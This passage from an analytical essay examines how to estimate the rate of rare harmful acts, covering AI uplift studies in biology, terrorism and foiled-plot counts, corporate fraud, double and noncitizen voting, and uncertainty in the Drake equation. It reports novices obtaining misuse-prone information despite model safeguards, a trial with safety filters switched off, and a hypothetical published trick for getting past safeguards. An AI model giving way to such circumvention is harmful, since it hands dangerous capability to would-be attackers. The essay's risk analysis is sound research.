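Sandberg and Nelson make two assumptions about power. The first is that the number of actors at each level of power follows a power law, with a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The second is that an actor's chance of completing any one step follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for the weakest actors, then rises quickly, and is close to one for the strongest. An actor has to complete every step to cause harm, so the chance of causing harm is the product of the chances of completing each step.

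A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. One strong actor has a 90% chance of success at each step, 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps required | Expected successes, one strong actor | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 24 |

When the task has ten steps, the strong actor is about six times as likely to cause harm as all the weak actors combined. With eight steps, the weak actors are the more likely source, and with five they produce about forty times as many successes as the strong actor. A technology that removes a few steps can therefore shift the main source of danger from governments to individuals, and the shift can be sudden.

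Some steps may be harder than others, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest ones then do most to hold actors back. Suppose a weak actor has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 1% chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five is 0.7%. Perfect help with the four easier steps would raise that only to 1%, while help that raised the chance at the hard step to 50% would raise the overall chance to 33%.

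The model covers only success among those who try, so it also needs a claim about motives. The strongest actors are mainly states, which have territory and people to lose. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how the Soviet Union and other states applied advanced science to biological weapons, but mentions no evidence that any of them directly tried to develop one that would threaten humanity's existence. It does warn that deterrence could lead a state to try in less stable times. If a weapon would kill its owner's population too, the actors most able to make it have strong reasons not to use it. The people without such reasons are mostly individuals and small groups, who are less able to make it.

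Something similar may hold among individuals. Trained scientists have the career that Amodei mentions, and they also have colleagues who may notice odd behavior. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the bioengineer Drew Endy described a cultural prohibition against using biology as a weapon. He treats this as a separate obstacle from the need for hands-on skill, which is hard to learn except through something like an apprenticeship. Scientists who have the skill have usually absorbed the prohibition too.

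The record in biology fits this picture fairly well. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with scientists from more than 30 academic institutes in Switzerland. Only one participant reported involvement in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Participants said that many of the tools had been available for years, yet they knew of only one large-scale misuse related to research, the anthrax letters of 2001. That case fits less well, because the FBI concluded that the sender was a senior scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, who would have had the training, the career and the colleagues. If the FBI was right, a negative relation between motive and ability lowers the number of dangerous experts, but not to zero.

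Studies of terrorists also suggest that willing people are not necessarily incompetent. Gwern cites research by the psychologist Ariel Merari, whose team interviewed the families of 32 of 34 Palestinian suicide bombers. The bombers had roughly the same spread of education, income and personality as the population they came from. They didn't need much skill, because an organization planned the attack and supplied the bomb. A group can combine one member's willingness with another's ability, but every new member is another person who might reveal the plot.

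### How far AI changes ability

A tool that supplies the missing skill would matter most to people who are willing but unable. In several studies from 2026, AI has so far helped beginners in biology much more with computer work than with laboratory work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult questions and computer tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Some could use several of the leading AI models of mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information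 with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

In laboratory work, by contrast, AI did not detectably help novices complete the core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without instructions or a teacher, on laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models with the safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance.

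Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the completion rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate was also compatible with no benefit. These results are roughly what Sandberg and Nelson's model would predict if AI helped with most steps but not the hardest one.

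Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the conversations and notebooks of participants in the 2025 trial and found that a lack of manual skill, which no chatbot could supply, only partly explained the failures. The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, so some participants who seemed to fail at the bench had no chance of succeeding there. Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence about how much help a novice could get by the end of 2026.

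Even so, AI does seem to help less with bench work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that working scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

All these studies estimate ability among people who agreed to take part in research. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The trial overstates how many people who want to commit mass murder would finish if they are less disciplined than these participants, and understates it if they are more determined. Biosecurity tests of AI models are even further from estimating real-world risk, a gap that Turner (2026) examines in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. None of this research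 tries to measure how many people want to do harm.

Some people with a motive to attack already use AI. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in October 2026 that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons, but the uses he described were for ordinary attacks.

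### Extreme harm and the effect of policing

A defender of the scale argument can accept that willing people are scarce and reply that some acts need only one. Deaths from terrorism are spread very unevenly across attacks. Of the more than 156,000 attacks since 1970 in the database that LaFree's group maintains, over half killed nobody and only 17 killed more than 300 people. A random sample of 1,000 of these attacks would have about a 90% chance of missing all 17. A long record of small attacks is therefore a poor guide to the worst ones, and is not very reassuring about a weapon that could kill millions.

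This reply is a good reason for precautions, because a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people is as bad, on average, as 100,000 deaths every year. But the severity of the event doesn't make it likely. If the expected count is 0.01 a year, almost every year passes without anyone causing one.

Another objection is that policing keeps the counts low, so they reflect how many attacks succeed rather than how many people are willing to attempt one. This is partly right. By Jenkins's account, American authorities had thwarted more than three-quarters of terrorist plots since September 2001. Taken at face value, this means they stopped at least three plots for every attack that went ahead. Since most plots involved one person, the 25 attackers imply a total of about 100 people who attacked or tried to. That is one in 600 of Jenkins's pool of 60,000 over 16 years, which is more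 worrying than the one in 2,400 who carried out attacks but still a tiny minority.

Many of the thwarted plots were also less serious than they sound. Mueller and a group of students analyzed 33 cases of attempted Islamic extremist terrorism in the United States. Schneier remarked in *Terrorism in the U.S. Since 9/11* that few of them were real and that law enforcement had created or helped along many of them. An undercover agent who supplies a fake bomb may be stopping a murderer, or may be providing the determination and skill that the suspect lacked. Jenkins also accepts that not every plot would have led to an attack. Mueller and Stewart reject the objection that effective counterterrorism explains the low number of deaths.

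British figures make the objection harder to dismiss. The BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5* reports that the authorities foiled 43 late-stage plots to commit mass murder between 2017 and October 2024. A year later, Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update* put the number since the start of 2020 at 19. If the two counts use the same definition, at least 24 of the plots date from 2017 to 2019, or about eight a year, compared with three or four a year afterwards. A count of successful attacks alone would miss most of the people behind these plots.

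Records of attacks and foiled plots leave out people who never start because they expect to get caught. Jenkins thinks arrests probably deterred some people, though nobody can prove it. LaFree adds that as more plots fail early, officials learn less about how dangerous they would have become. So the number of attacks and foiled plots together is a lower limit on how many people would act if there were no police.

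Policing is a much weaker explanation for the absence of poisoned Halloween candy. Many hospitals began to X-ray treats only after Best had started his research, and an X-ray wouldn't reveal poison. Fear of prison may have deterred some people, but thousands of Americans still committed murder in each of those years.

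## The case for measuring first: what fraud research found

People who want to measure first accept part of the scale argument. If many people can do a harmful thing and would gain from it, that is a good reason to look for it. But the number of people and their opportunity are the same whether one person in ten does it or one in ten million, so the only way to learn the rate is to look. Friends assured Best that strangers poison Halloween candy, but Best checked old newspapers and found otherwise.

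Searching has its own difficulties, because a count of known cases leaves out people who got away with it and may include people who did nothing wrong. Let d be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the search finds an act that occurred, and let f be the chance that it wrongly counts an innocent case. Then:

cases counted = N × p × d + N × (1 − p) × f

Here N × p × d is the number of real acts found, and N × (1 − p) × f is the number of false positives. If p is 1 in 10 and f is 1 in 1,000, false positives hardly matter, and the main worry is the real acts the search misses. If p is 1 in 10,000 and f is still 1 in 1,000, even a search that finds every real act turns up ten innocent cases for each guilty one. Fraud researchers have found both situations. Among large companies, the true number of frauds was about three times the known number. Among American voters, at most 33,000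 of about three million apparent double votes were real.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) tried to estimate how many frauds at large American companies go undetected. Known frauds show only the product of p and d. If 3% of firms are caught cheating, perhaps 3% cheat and all are caught, or perhaps 30% cheat and a tenth of those are caught. To separate p from d, the researchers needed a group of firms in which almost every fraud would be detected.

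They found one in the former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke that autumn and led to Andersen's collapse. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for fraud in the accounts they took over. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists were also looking for similar fraud at these firms. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so the firms could not have cleaned up their accounts beforehand.

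The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide large firms into 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 others.
2. In each group, count the frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.
3. Assume that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients.
4. Divide the share of other firms with an exposed fraud by the share of former Andersen clients with one. The result is d under ordinary scrutiny.

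If 100 in every 1,000 firms were cheating, for example, scrutiny would expose 100 per 1,000 among the former Andersen clients. If only 33 per 1,000 were exposed among other firms, d would be 0.33. The researchers made this comparison for four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients exposed | Other firms exposed | Estimate of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
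| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Misconduct that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the top two rows most, because they cover the kinds of misconduct that a suspicious new auditor would find. An auditor is much less likely to discover price fixing between competing auction houses, for example, which also counts as securities fraud if the company hides it from shareholders. Pooling the top two rows gives their best estimate of d, 0.33 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three stay hidden.

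The extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds at former Andersen clients, so the true d is lower than 0.33 and even more fraud is hidden. The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups could be wrong in either direction. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures of actual or suspected fraud for 1998 to 2000, before the collapse, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, and again found no statistically significant difference.

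The smallest counts are still a weakness, since the 0.29 in the top row depends on seven firms and would have been 0.41 with five. Andersen also had more clients in some industries than in others. When the researchers left out communications and transport companies, the estimate in the top row doubled to 0.59, though the one for restated accounts barely moved. Finally, nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that a calmer auditor would reasonably have thought unnecessary. If so, some of the extra cases would be false positives, and less fraud would be hidden than the ratio suggests.

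To estimate p from d, Dyck and colleagues started with the share of large firms that were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, which averaged 3.4% a year between 1998 and early 2005. Dividing that share by 0.33 gives 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. This estimate applies the d for accounting fraud to securities fraud in general. Using the 0.47 from the third row instead gives 7%. The frauds counted are all alleged, because the companies settled the lawsuits before any court could decide whether anyone had intended to deceive.

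The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as fraud. By the loosest measure, restated accounts, about 41% of large firms misreport in an average year. Dyck and colleagues cite another model in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected.

It was already clear before this study that some large companies commit fraud. Even if the known frauds were the only ones, the chance of at least one among 100 such firms in a given year would be about 97%. If the annual rate is 10%, the chance is 99.997%. The study changed the estimate of how common fraud is, by showing that known cases make up only about a third of the total.

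### Three million pairs of votes

Double voting looks easy in the United States. People who move to another state often stay registered in the old one, and no national authority keeps a single list of voters. In the 2012 presidential election, about three million pairs of voting records shared a first name, last name and date of birth. Anyone who already believed that some people must be voting twice could have taken these pairs as proof that millions did.

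Most of the pairs are coincidences. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of coincidences and subtracted it from the number of matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 voters born in 1970 are called Michael Brown. They form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. If birthdays were spread evenly over the year, one pair in 365 would share a birthday by chance, or about 123 pairs. If the records contain 125 matches, about two of them are probably double votes, although nobody can tell which two. Adding up these surpluses over every name and birth year gives a national total.

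However, birthdays are not spread evenly. More babies are born on weekdays than at weekends, women called June tend to have been born in June, and many Josefinas were born on March 19, their name day. These patterns make it more likely that two people with the same name share a birth date. Goel and colleagues accounted for them in their model, which made their estimate of double voting about a quarter lower than if they had assumed evenly spread birthdays. An earlier method, which also ignored how names go in and out of fashion, would have given an estimate about ten times as high from the same records.

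The researchers left out records that looked unreliable, such as the improbable 14% with a birthday on the first of a month, which officials sometimes enter when they don't know the real date. The remaining 104 million records contained 763,133 matching pairs. Using the model, the researchers attributed about 21,700 of these pairs to double voting. Scaled up to all 129 million votes, that is about 33,000 double votes, or one per 4,000 votes.

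About 97% of the matches were coincidences, so if the model had underestimated the number of coincidences by only 3%, that error would account for all the apparent double votes. The researchers therefore needed another way to tell whether two records belonged to one person. They used data from Iowa, which had compared its registrations with those of other states in a program called Interstate Crosscheck. For some pairs, the data showed whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers matched. Two different people would share those digits only one time in 10,000.

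Among the pairs in which both registrations had a vote in 2012, the digits matched in seven cases and differed in 1,476. So about 0.5% of these pairs were possible double votes, compared with the 0.6% the model predicted for the same states. This is good evidence that the model subtracts roughly the right number of coincidences.

The digits cannot show that anyone voted twice, because an official may have marked the wrong person as having voted. This happened to Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative. Records showed him voting in both North and South Carolina in 2004, but his mother had cast the South Carolina vote, signing the poll book next to his old registration.

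Even rare errors of this kind can distort the estimate. Goel and colleagues estimated that about 1.6 million of the voters in their main sample had a second registration in another state. If officials wrongly marked 1.3% of those second registrations as used, they would create about 21,000 false double votes, enough to account for nearly all the estimated double votes. To measure how often this happens, the researchers compared paper poll books with electronic records in 47 Philadelphia precincts. About 1% of the registrations that were unused according to the poll books were marked as used in the electronic records. If the rest of the country is like Philadelphia, the estimate falls to about one double vote per 13,000 votes. Nobody knows whether it is, so the true rate could be higher or close to zero.

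The Iowa data also show how few people use an opportunity to vote twice. Of nearly 26,000 people known to be registered in both Iowa and another state, at most seven voted with both registrations, or about one in 3,700. Goel and colleagues warn that the rate in this group may be unusually low, but someone who counted only the opportunities would still have greatly overestimated double voting. In 2013 Crosscheck reported finding 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters", meaning registrations with the same name and birth date.

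Despite this evidence, some double voting probably occurs, since even a rate of one per million votes would mean about 129 double votes in a presidential election. But the evidence undermines the claim that double voting is common, and the right response depends on how common it is. Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older of two registrations that seemed to belong to the same person. Goel and colleagues calculated that this could block more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. For corporate fraud, the same kind of calculation favored intervention. Dyck and colleagues estimated that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened financial reporting in 2002, cost companies up to $20 billion a year, and that it would pay for itself if it cut the share of firms committing fraud from 10% to 9%.

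### How surveys produce rare offenders

Asking people directly still produces false positives. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) describes an American survey in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy also said they had been virgins at the time. When the real number of cases is close to zero, almost everyone who reports one has made a mistake, misunderstood the question or lied. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false reports grows with it.

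Political scientists have argued for years over whether this explains a well-known estimate of illegal voting by noncitizens. Richman, Chattha and Earnest (2014), in *Do Non-Citizens Vote in U.S. Elections?*, used a 2008 internet survey of 32,800 people, 339 of whom described themselves as noncitizens. Of these, 38 either said they had voted or had a vote in official records, but only five met both conditions. After adjusting for people who misreport whether they voted, Richman and colleagues estimated that 6.4% of noncitizens had voted, or 1.2 million people, with a range of 38,000 to 2.8 million. They thought these votes had probably decided a Senate seat in Minnesota. Donald Trump quoted the study in the 2016 presidential campaign. In *some thoughts on non citizen voting* (2016), Richman stood by it but encouraged people to read the critiques.

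The main critique came from Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner (2015), some of whom had helped run the survey. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, they imagine 20,000 respondents, made up of 19,500 citizens and 500 noncitizens. Suppose no noncitizens vote, 70% of citizens do, and one citizen in 1,000 accidentally ticks the noncitizen box. About 19 citizens would then be counted as noncitizens, and 13 of them would have voted. A researcher would find 13 voters among 519 apparent noncitizens, a rate of 2.5%, even though the true rate is zero.

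An error rate of one in 1,000 is realistic. The survey team had interviewed some of the same people in both 2010 and 2012, and 0.1% of those who said they were citizens in 2010 said in 2012 that they were not. Another 85 people said in both years that they were noncitizens, so they very probably were, and none of them had a confirmed vote in 2010. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that the likely share of noncitizens who vote is zero.

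A sample of 85 people is too small to support that conclusion. Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2017) correctly replied in *A Valid Analysis of a Small Subsample* that if 1.3% of noncitizens had voted in 2010, there would still have been a 32% chance of finding no voters among 85. If 6.4% had voted, the chance would have been only 0.4%, but 6.4% was their estimate for a presidential election, and turnout is lower in midterms like 2010. Their estimate for 2010 was 2.2%, which gives about a 15% chance of finding no voters.

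They also had evidence that the apparent noncitizen voters were not just citizens who had ticked the wrong box. In the 2012 survey, 57% of citizens wanted more border patrols, compared with 32% of noncitizens who had not voted and 22% of the 32 apparent noncitizens with a confirmed vote. If those 32 people had mostly been citizens, their answers should have looked more like those of other citizens. This is a reasonable argument that some of them were real noncitizens, although the sample is small and citizens who tick the wrong box may differ from other citizens. It doesn't show that the 6.4% is accurate, because a handful of mistaken citizens would be enough to inflate a rate that low.

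Since then, officials have checked the voter rolls directly, which avoids relying on a few dozen survey answers. *Non-citizen Voter Roll Investigation* (2026), compiled by the election news site Declare, lists the results by state. Iowa confirmed 277 noncitizens among about 2.1 million registered voters, and 35 of them had voted in November 2024. Michigan, with 7.2 million registered voters, found 15 apparent noncitizens who had voted in that election. Louisiana found 83 who had voted at least once since the 1980s. In October 2026, Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reported 125 cases, some only referred for investigation, among more than 20 million registered voters in Texas and Arizona's largest county.

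These checks surely miss people whose citizenship status the government has recorded wrongly or not at all. But 1.2 million illegal votes would have been almost 1% of the votes cast in 2008, while Iowa's 35 voters are one in 60,000 of the state's registered voters. Iowa has a smaller share of noncitizens than the country as a whole, but not several hundred times smaller. So the estimate of 1.2 million was almost certainly far too high, though the estimate of zero was slightly too low.

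Checking records creates false positives too. Alabama's secretary of state identified 3,251 possible noncitizens on the rolls, but in January 2026 reported 186, of whom 25 had voted. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) describes an examination of a federal computer program that many states use to check citizenship, in which 22% of the people flagged turned out to be citizens. An official who assumed that everyone flagged was a noncitizen would overstate the problem and take the vote away from eligible people.

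### Why fraud is common and double voting rare

Companies and voters both have plenty of opportunity to cheat, so the difference in rates must come from something else, partly motive. A manager who inflates profits may get a bonus, a higher share price or another year in the job, which are all ordinary things to want. Someone who votes twice adds one vote to a total of 129 million, which almost never changes the result.

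A manager also gets many more chances to cheat than a voter, who can vote twice only when there is an election. A listed company publishes accounts every quarter, and its managers can cheat in each report, often to hide earlier cheating. The Japanese company Olympus, for example, used bad acquisitions and accounting tricks to conceal a loss of $730 million for twenty years. A large firm also has many people who could commit fraud on its behalf, so a rate of 10% per firm means a much lower rate per person.

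The penalties also differ. Exposure of a fraud costs a company about a quarter of its market value, according to research that Dyck and colleagues cite, but a manager who owns 1% of the shares bears only 1% of that loss. Two-thirds of corporate frauds stay hidden, and the accused usually settle before a verdict. Voting twice, by contrast, is a federal and a state crime, and a noncitizen who votes can face deportation, so few people would take the risk for so little gain.

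This explanation is plausible, but it is easier to give once we know the answers. In 2000, somebody could have argued just as plausibly that large companies rarely commit fraud, because auditors, analysts and the SEC all watch them. The reasoning also works only for people who know about the penalty they are risking. Richman and colleagues found that noncitizens without a college degree were more likely to have a confirmed vote, and suggested that some of them may not have known that it was illegal, though this is only weak evidence given the doubts about who these respondents were.

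Motive, repeated opportunity, and the balance of gain and risk can therefore help us guess whether an act is closer to corporate fraud or to double voting. Using an AI system to write scam emails resembles corporate fraud because it makes money and the scammer can repeat it every day. Using one to start an epidemic doesn't make money and could kill the person who does it. This comparison gives us good reason to expect very different rates, but we can't use it to determine whether the lower rate is one in a million or one in a billion.

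### Harms that nobody can audit in time

The demand to measure first works best for acts that are frequent and do bearable harm each time. Dyck and colleagues could estimate d only because a major auditor had collapsed, and by then investors had lost a great deal of money. Their estimate uses frauds that began before December 2001, and they say they cannot tell whether the Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced fraud after that. Their study came out in 2023. Goel and colleagues published their estimate for the 2012 election in 2020. Delays like these are tolerable when behavior changes slowly, but a measured rate of AI misuse could be out of date within months, because a new model may let people do things that the previous one didn't.

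The bigger problem is that some acts are too destructive to wait for a sample. A researcher can learn about fraud from hundreds of cases because companies and their shareholders mostly survive them. The first engineered pandemic that a researcher could count might kill millions of people. The absence of such cases is some evidence that p is low, but it may be weak evidence about a tool that has existed for only a year.

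Researchers can measure the steps that come before the harm by counting foiled plots, suspicious purchases of materials, or dangerous requests to an AI system. AI companies have the logs to count such requests, and OpenAI has published prevalence figures for some kinds of conversation. Counting these earlier steps could narrow down how many people want to do the act and how many try, which are the parts of p that Righetti had to guess.

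These searches are also likely to produce far more false positives than real cases. Suppose that one in a million of a billion users is planning an attack, and that a filter catches all 1,000 of them but also flags one innocent user in 1,000. The filter then flags about a million innocent people, including novelists, students and biologists, and only about one flagged user in 1,000 is a real planner. To estimate the rate of planning from the flags, investigators would have to examine a random sample closely enough to tell planners from innocent users. Even 3,000 investigations would find only about three planners on average.

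Even an unlikely catastrophe can justify a precaution, so governments don't necessarily have to wait for better data before they restrict something. But the less anyone can measure, the more the decision depends on estimates like Righetti's, whose highest and lowest figures for the yearly risk differ by a factor of more than 80. A government might reasonably impose much stricter restrictions if the highest figure were right than if the lowest were, and it has to decide before anyone can know which is closer to the truth.

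## How sure the rate is, and whether people act independently

Two people with the same best guess for p can still disagree about whether somebody does the act, because they differ over how wrong the guess might be. Someone who believes in a residual fraction thinks p can't be much lower than the guess. Someone who thinks willing people are scarce suspects it could be a thousand times lower. Others want to measure p first, because they doubt anybody can otherwise tell how low it is. The formula leaves out this doubt because it takes a single value of p. It also treats each agent's choice as independent of the others. Both simplifications can make the conclusion look much more certain than it is.

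### One million agents and an uncertain rate

Suppose that one million people have a tool, and that the yearly rate of some harmful act, p, is somewhere between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range covers six factors of ten, and p is equally likely to lie in each.

The average of p over this range is about 1 in 138,000, which gives an average expected count of 7.2 acts a year. If we put that count into the formula, the chance of at least one act is 1 − e^(−7.2), or 99.9%. But if we calculate the chance separately for each band, the results are very different.

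| If p lies between | Expected count | Average chance of at least one act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100 million | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million | 0.01 to 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million | 0.1 to 1 | 30% |
| 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 | over 99.99% |

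The average of the six chances is about 38%. The two methods disagree because 90% of the average rate comes from the highest band, which has only a one in six chance of being the right one. If p lies in that band, the expected number of acts is about 39 a year. This greatly raises the average count, but it can't raise the chance of at least one act above 100%, and an expected count of three is enough to bring that chance to 95%.

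The mathematical reason is Jensen's inequality. Plotted against p, the chance of at least one act rises steeply at first and then flattens out as it approaches 100%. Mathematicians call a curve that bends this way concave. Jensen's inequality says that for a concave function, the average of the function's values is never higher than the function's value at the average:

average of [1 − (1 − p)^N] ≤ 1 − (1 − average p)^N

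With more than one agent, the two sides are equal only if there is no uncertainty about p. Suppose, for example, that the expected count is equally likely to be 0 or 20. Its average is 10, and the formula then gives a 99.995% chance that someone does the act. But nobody does it if the expected count is 0, so the real chance is 50%.

Using the average of p therefore always overstates the chance of at least one act, while using the median can understate it. In the million-agent example, half of the probability lies below 1 in 10 million, and putting that value into the formula gives only 9.5%. A "best guess" for p could mean either the average or the median, and neither gives the right chance of at least one act.

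The average of 7.2 acts a year is still correct, and if each act does the same harm, it is the right figure for working out the expected harm. But it doesn't follow that an act is nearly certain. In the example, there is about a 62% chance that nobody does the act this year, a 20% chance of one to nine acts, and a 17% chance of ten or more.

One reason to give each factor of ten equal weight is that this kind of uncertainty tends to arise when a quantity depends on many modestly uncertain factors, according to *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). The rate of a harmful act is a product of four such factors: wanting to, being able to, trying and succeeding. If the highest plausible value of each is 30 times the lowest, the highest plausible product is 810,000 times the lowest, which is almost six factors of ten. The ends of that range would be less likely than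 the middle, though, because they require all four factors to be very high or all four to be very low.

The 38% also depends heavily on how low the range goes. If we add three bands at the bottom, so that p could be as low as 1 in 10 trillion, the chance falls to 25%. If we remove the bottom three bands instead, it rises to 74%. The first change would barely affect an answer based only on the average rate, which would go from 99.9% to 99.2%.

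The chance of an act rises slowly with the number of agents. With the original range for p, each tenfold increase in N adds about 17 percentage points, so the chance is 54% with ten million agents and 87% with a billion.

### The same correction applied to alien civilizations

Astronomers have long made a similar argument from large numbers. There are so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilizations, yet nobody has found any. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?", and the puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox.

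People often use the Drake equation to estimate the expected number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a detectable civilization lasts. Most people enter a single guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that using single guesses creates the paradox.

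"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with a toy model. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 10^43. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the average number is still 100, but 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low factors can make the product hundreds of times smaller.

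Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with ranges meant to reflect what scientists know about the real factors. The mean number of civilizations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. There was a 52% chance that the expected number in our galaxy is below one, which they treat as the chance that we are alone here, and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they built the ranges from other researchers' published guesses, which are mostly more optimistic, the two chances were still 30% and 10%. Our failure to find another civilization should raise these probabilities, by an amount that depends on what has been ruled out. Finding nothing around a thousand nearby stars raises the 52% only to 53%, while the absence of any civilization that has spread across the galaxy raises it to 99.6%.

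These results depend mostly on one factor, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Nobody knows how life began, so Sandberg and colleagues describe the rate at which it begins using a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten. That width is a judgment about how little we know, and a much narrower curve could not produce the 38%. If life begins on at least one suitable planet in 100,000, the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is at least one, even with every other factor at the bottom of its range. Likewise, once people admit that they don't know p for a harmful act, the answer depends on how low they allow p to be.

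The newest reply tries to exclude the lowest rates by counting humanity as evidence. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, point out that the equation covers all civilizations, including ours, so any estimate must allow for at least one. They drop every rate that would give the observable universe less than a 5% chance of containing a civilization. When they reran the 2018 model without this correction, they got a 26% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, compared with 38% in the original. Dropping the lowest rates reduced that to 2.4%. For our galaxy, the correction reduced the chance only from 48% to 32%.

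The 2.4% is the chance that the expected number of civilizations is below one, which isn't quite the chance that we are alone. Baak and Snoek calculate that if the expected number is exactly one, the chance of a second civilization, given that ours exists, is 42%.

A deeper problem is whether our own existence is evidence about how often life begins. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, think it isn't, because nobody could ask the question on a planet where life never began. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that this is disputed. People who reason about crime can mostly ignore the problem. Joel Best would have existed whether or not anybody had poisoned a stranger's child at Halloween, so a confirmed poisoning would have been good evidence against the lowest rates.

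Kipping and Lewis also explain why a middling result would be surprising. They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone tries to dissolve an unknown chemical in a long row of beakers of water. The chemical will probably dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or in hardly any. For it to dissolve in half of them, their slightly different temperatures would have to fall right around the point where it starts to dissolve. Similarly, they conclude that if the rate for planets could be anything across many factors of ten, the universe is probably either nearly empty or nearly full. The million-agent example is partly similar, since the chance of an act is either below 5% or above 99% in four of the six bands. Someone who says 38% is mostly unsure whether the act almost never happens or happens all the time.

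### When one condition governs everybody

So far, we have assumed that agents choose independently once we fix p. But often something they share affects all of them at once. Suppose an AI system's safeguards stop everyone who wants to misuse it in a certain way, unless somebody publishes a trick for getting past them. There is a 5% chance that someone publishes one this year, and if that happens, 200 people will use it.

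If a trick has a 5% chance of coming out each year and 200 people are waiting to use it, the expected number of acts per year is 0.05 × 200, or 10. If those ten expected acts came from independent choices spread over the population, the chance of at least one would be 99.995%. But in 95 years out of 100 no trick comes out and nobody acts, so the chance of any act in a given year is about 5%. If 20,000 people were waiting, the expected number would rise to 1,000, but the chance of any act would still be about 5%.

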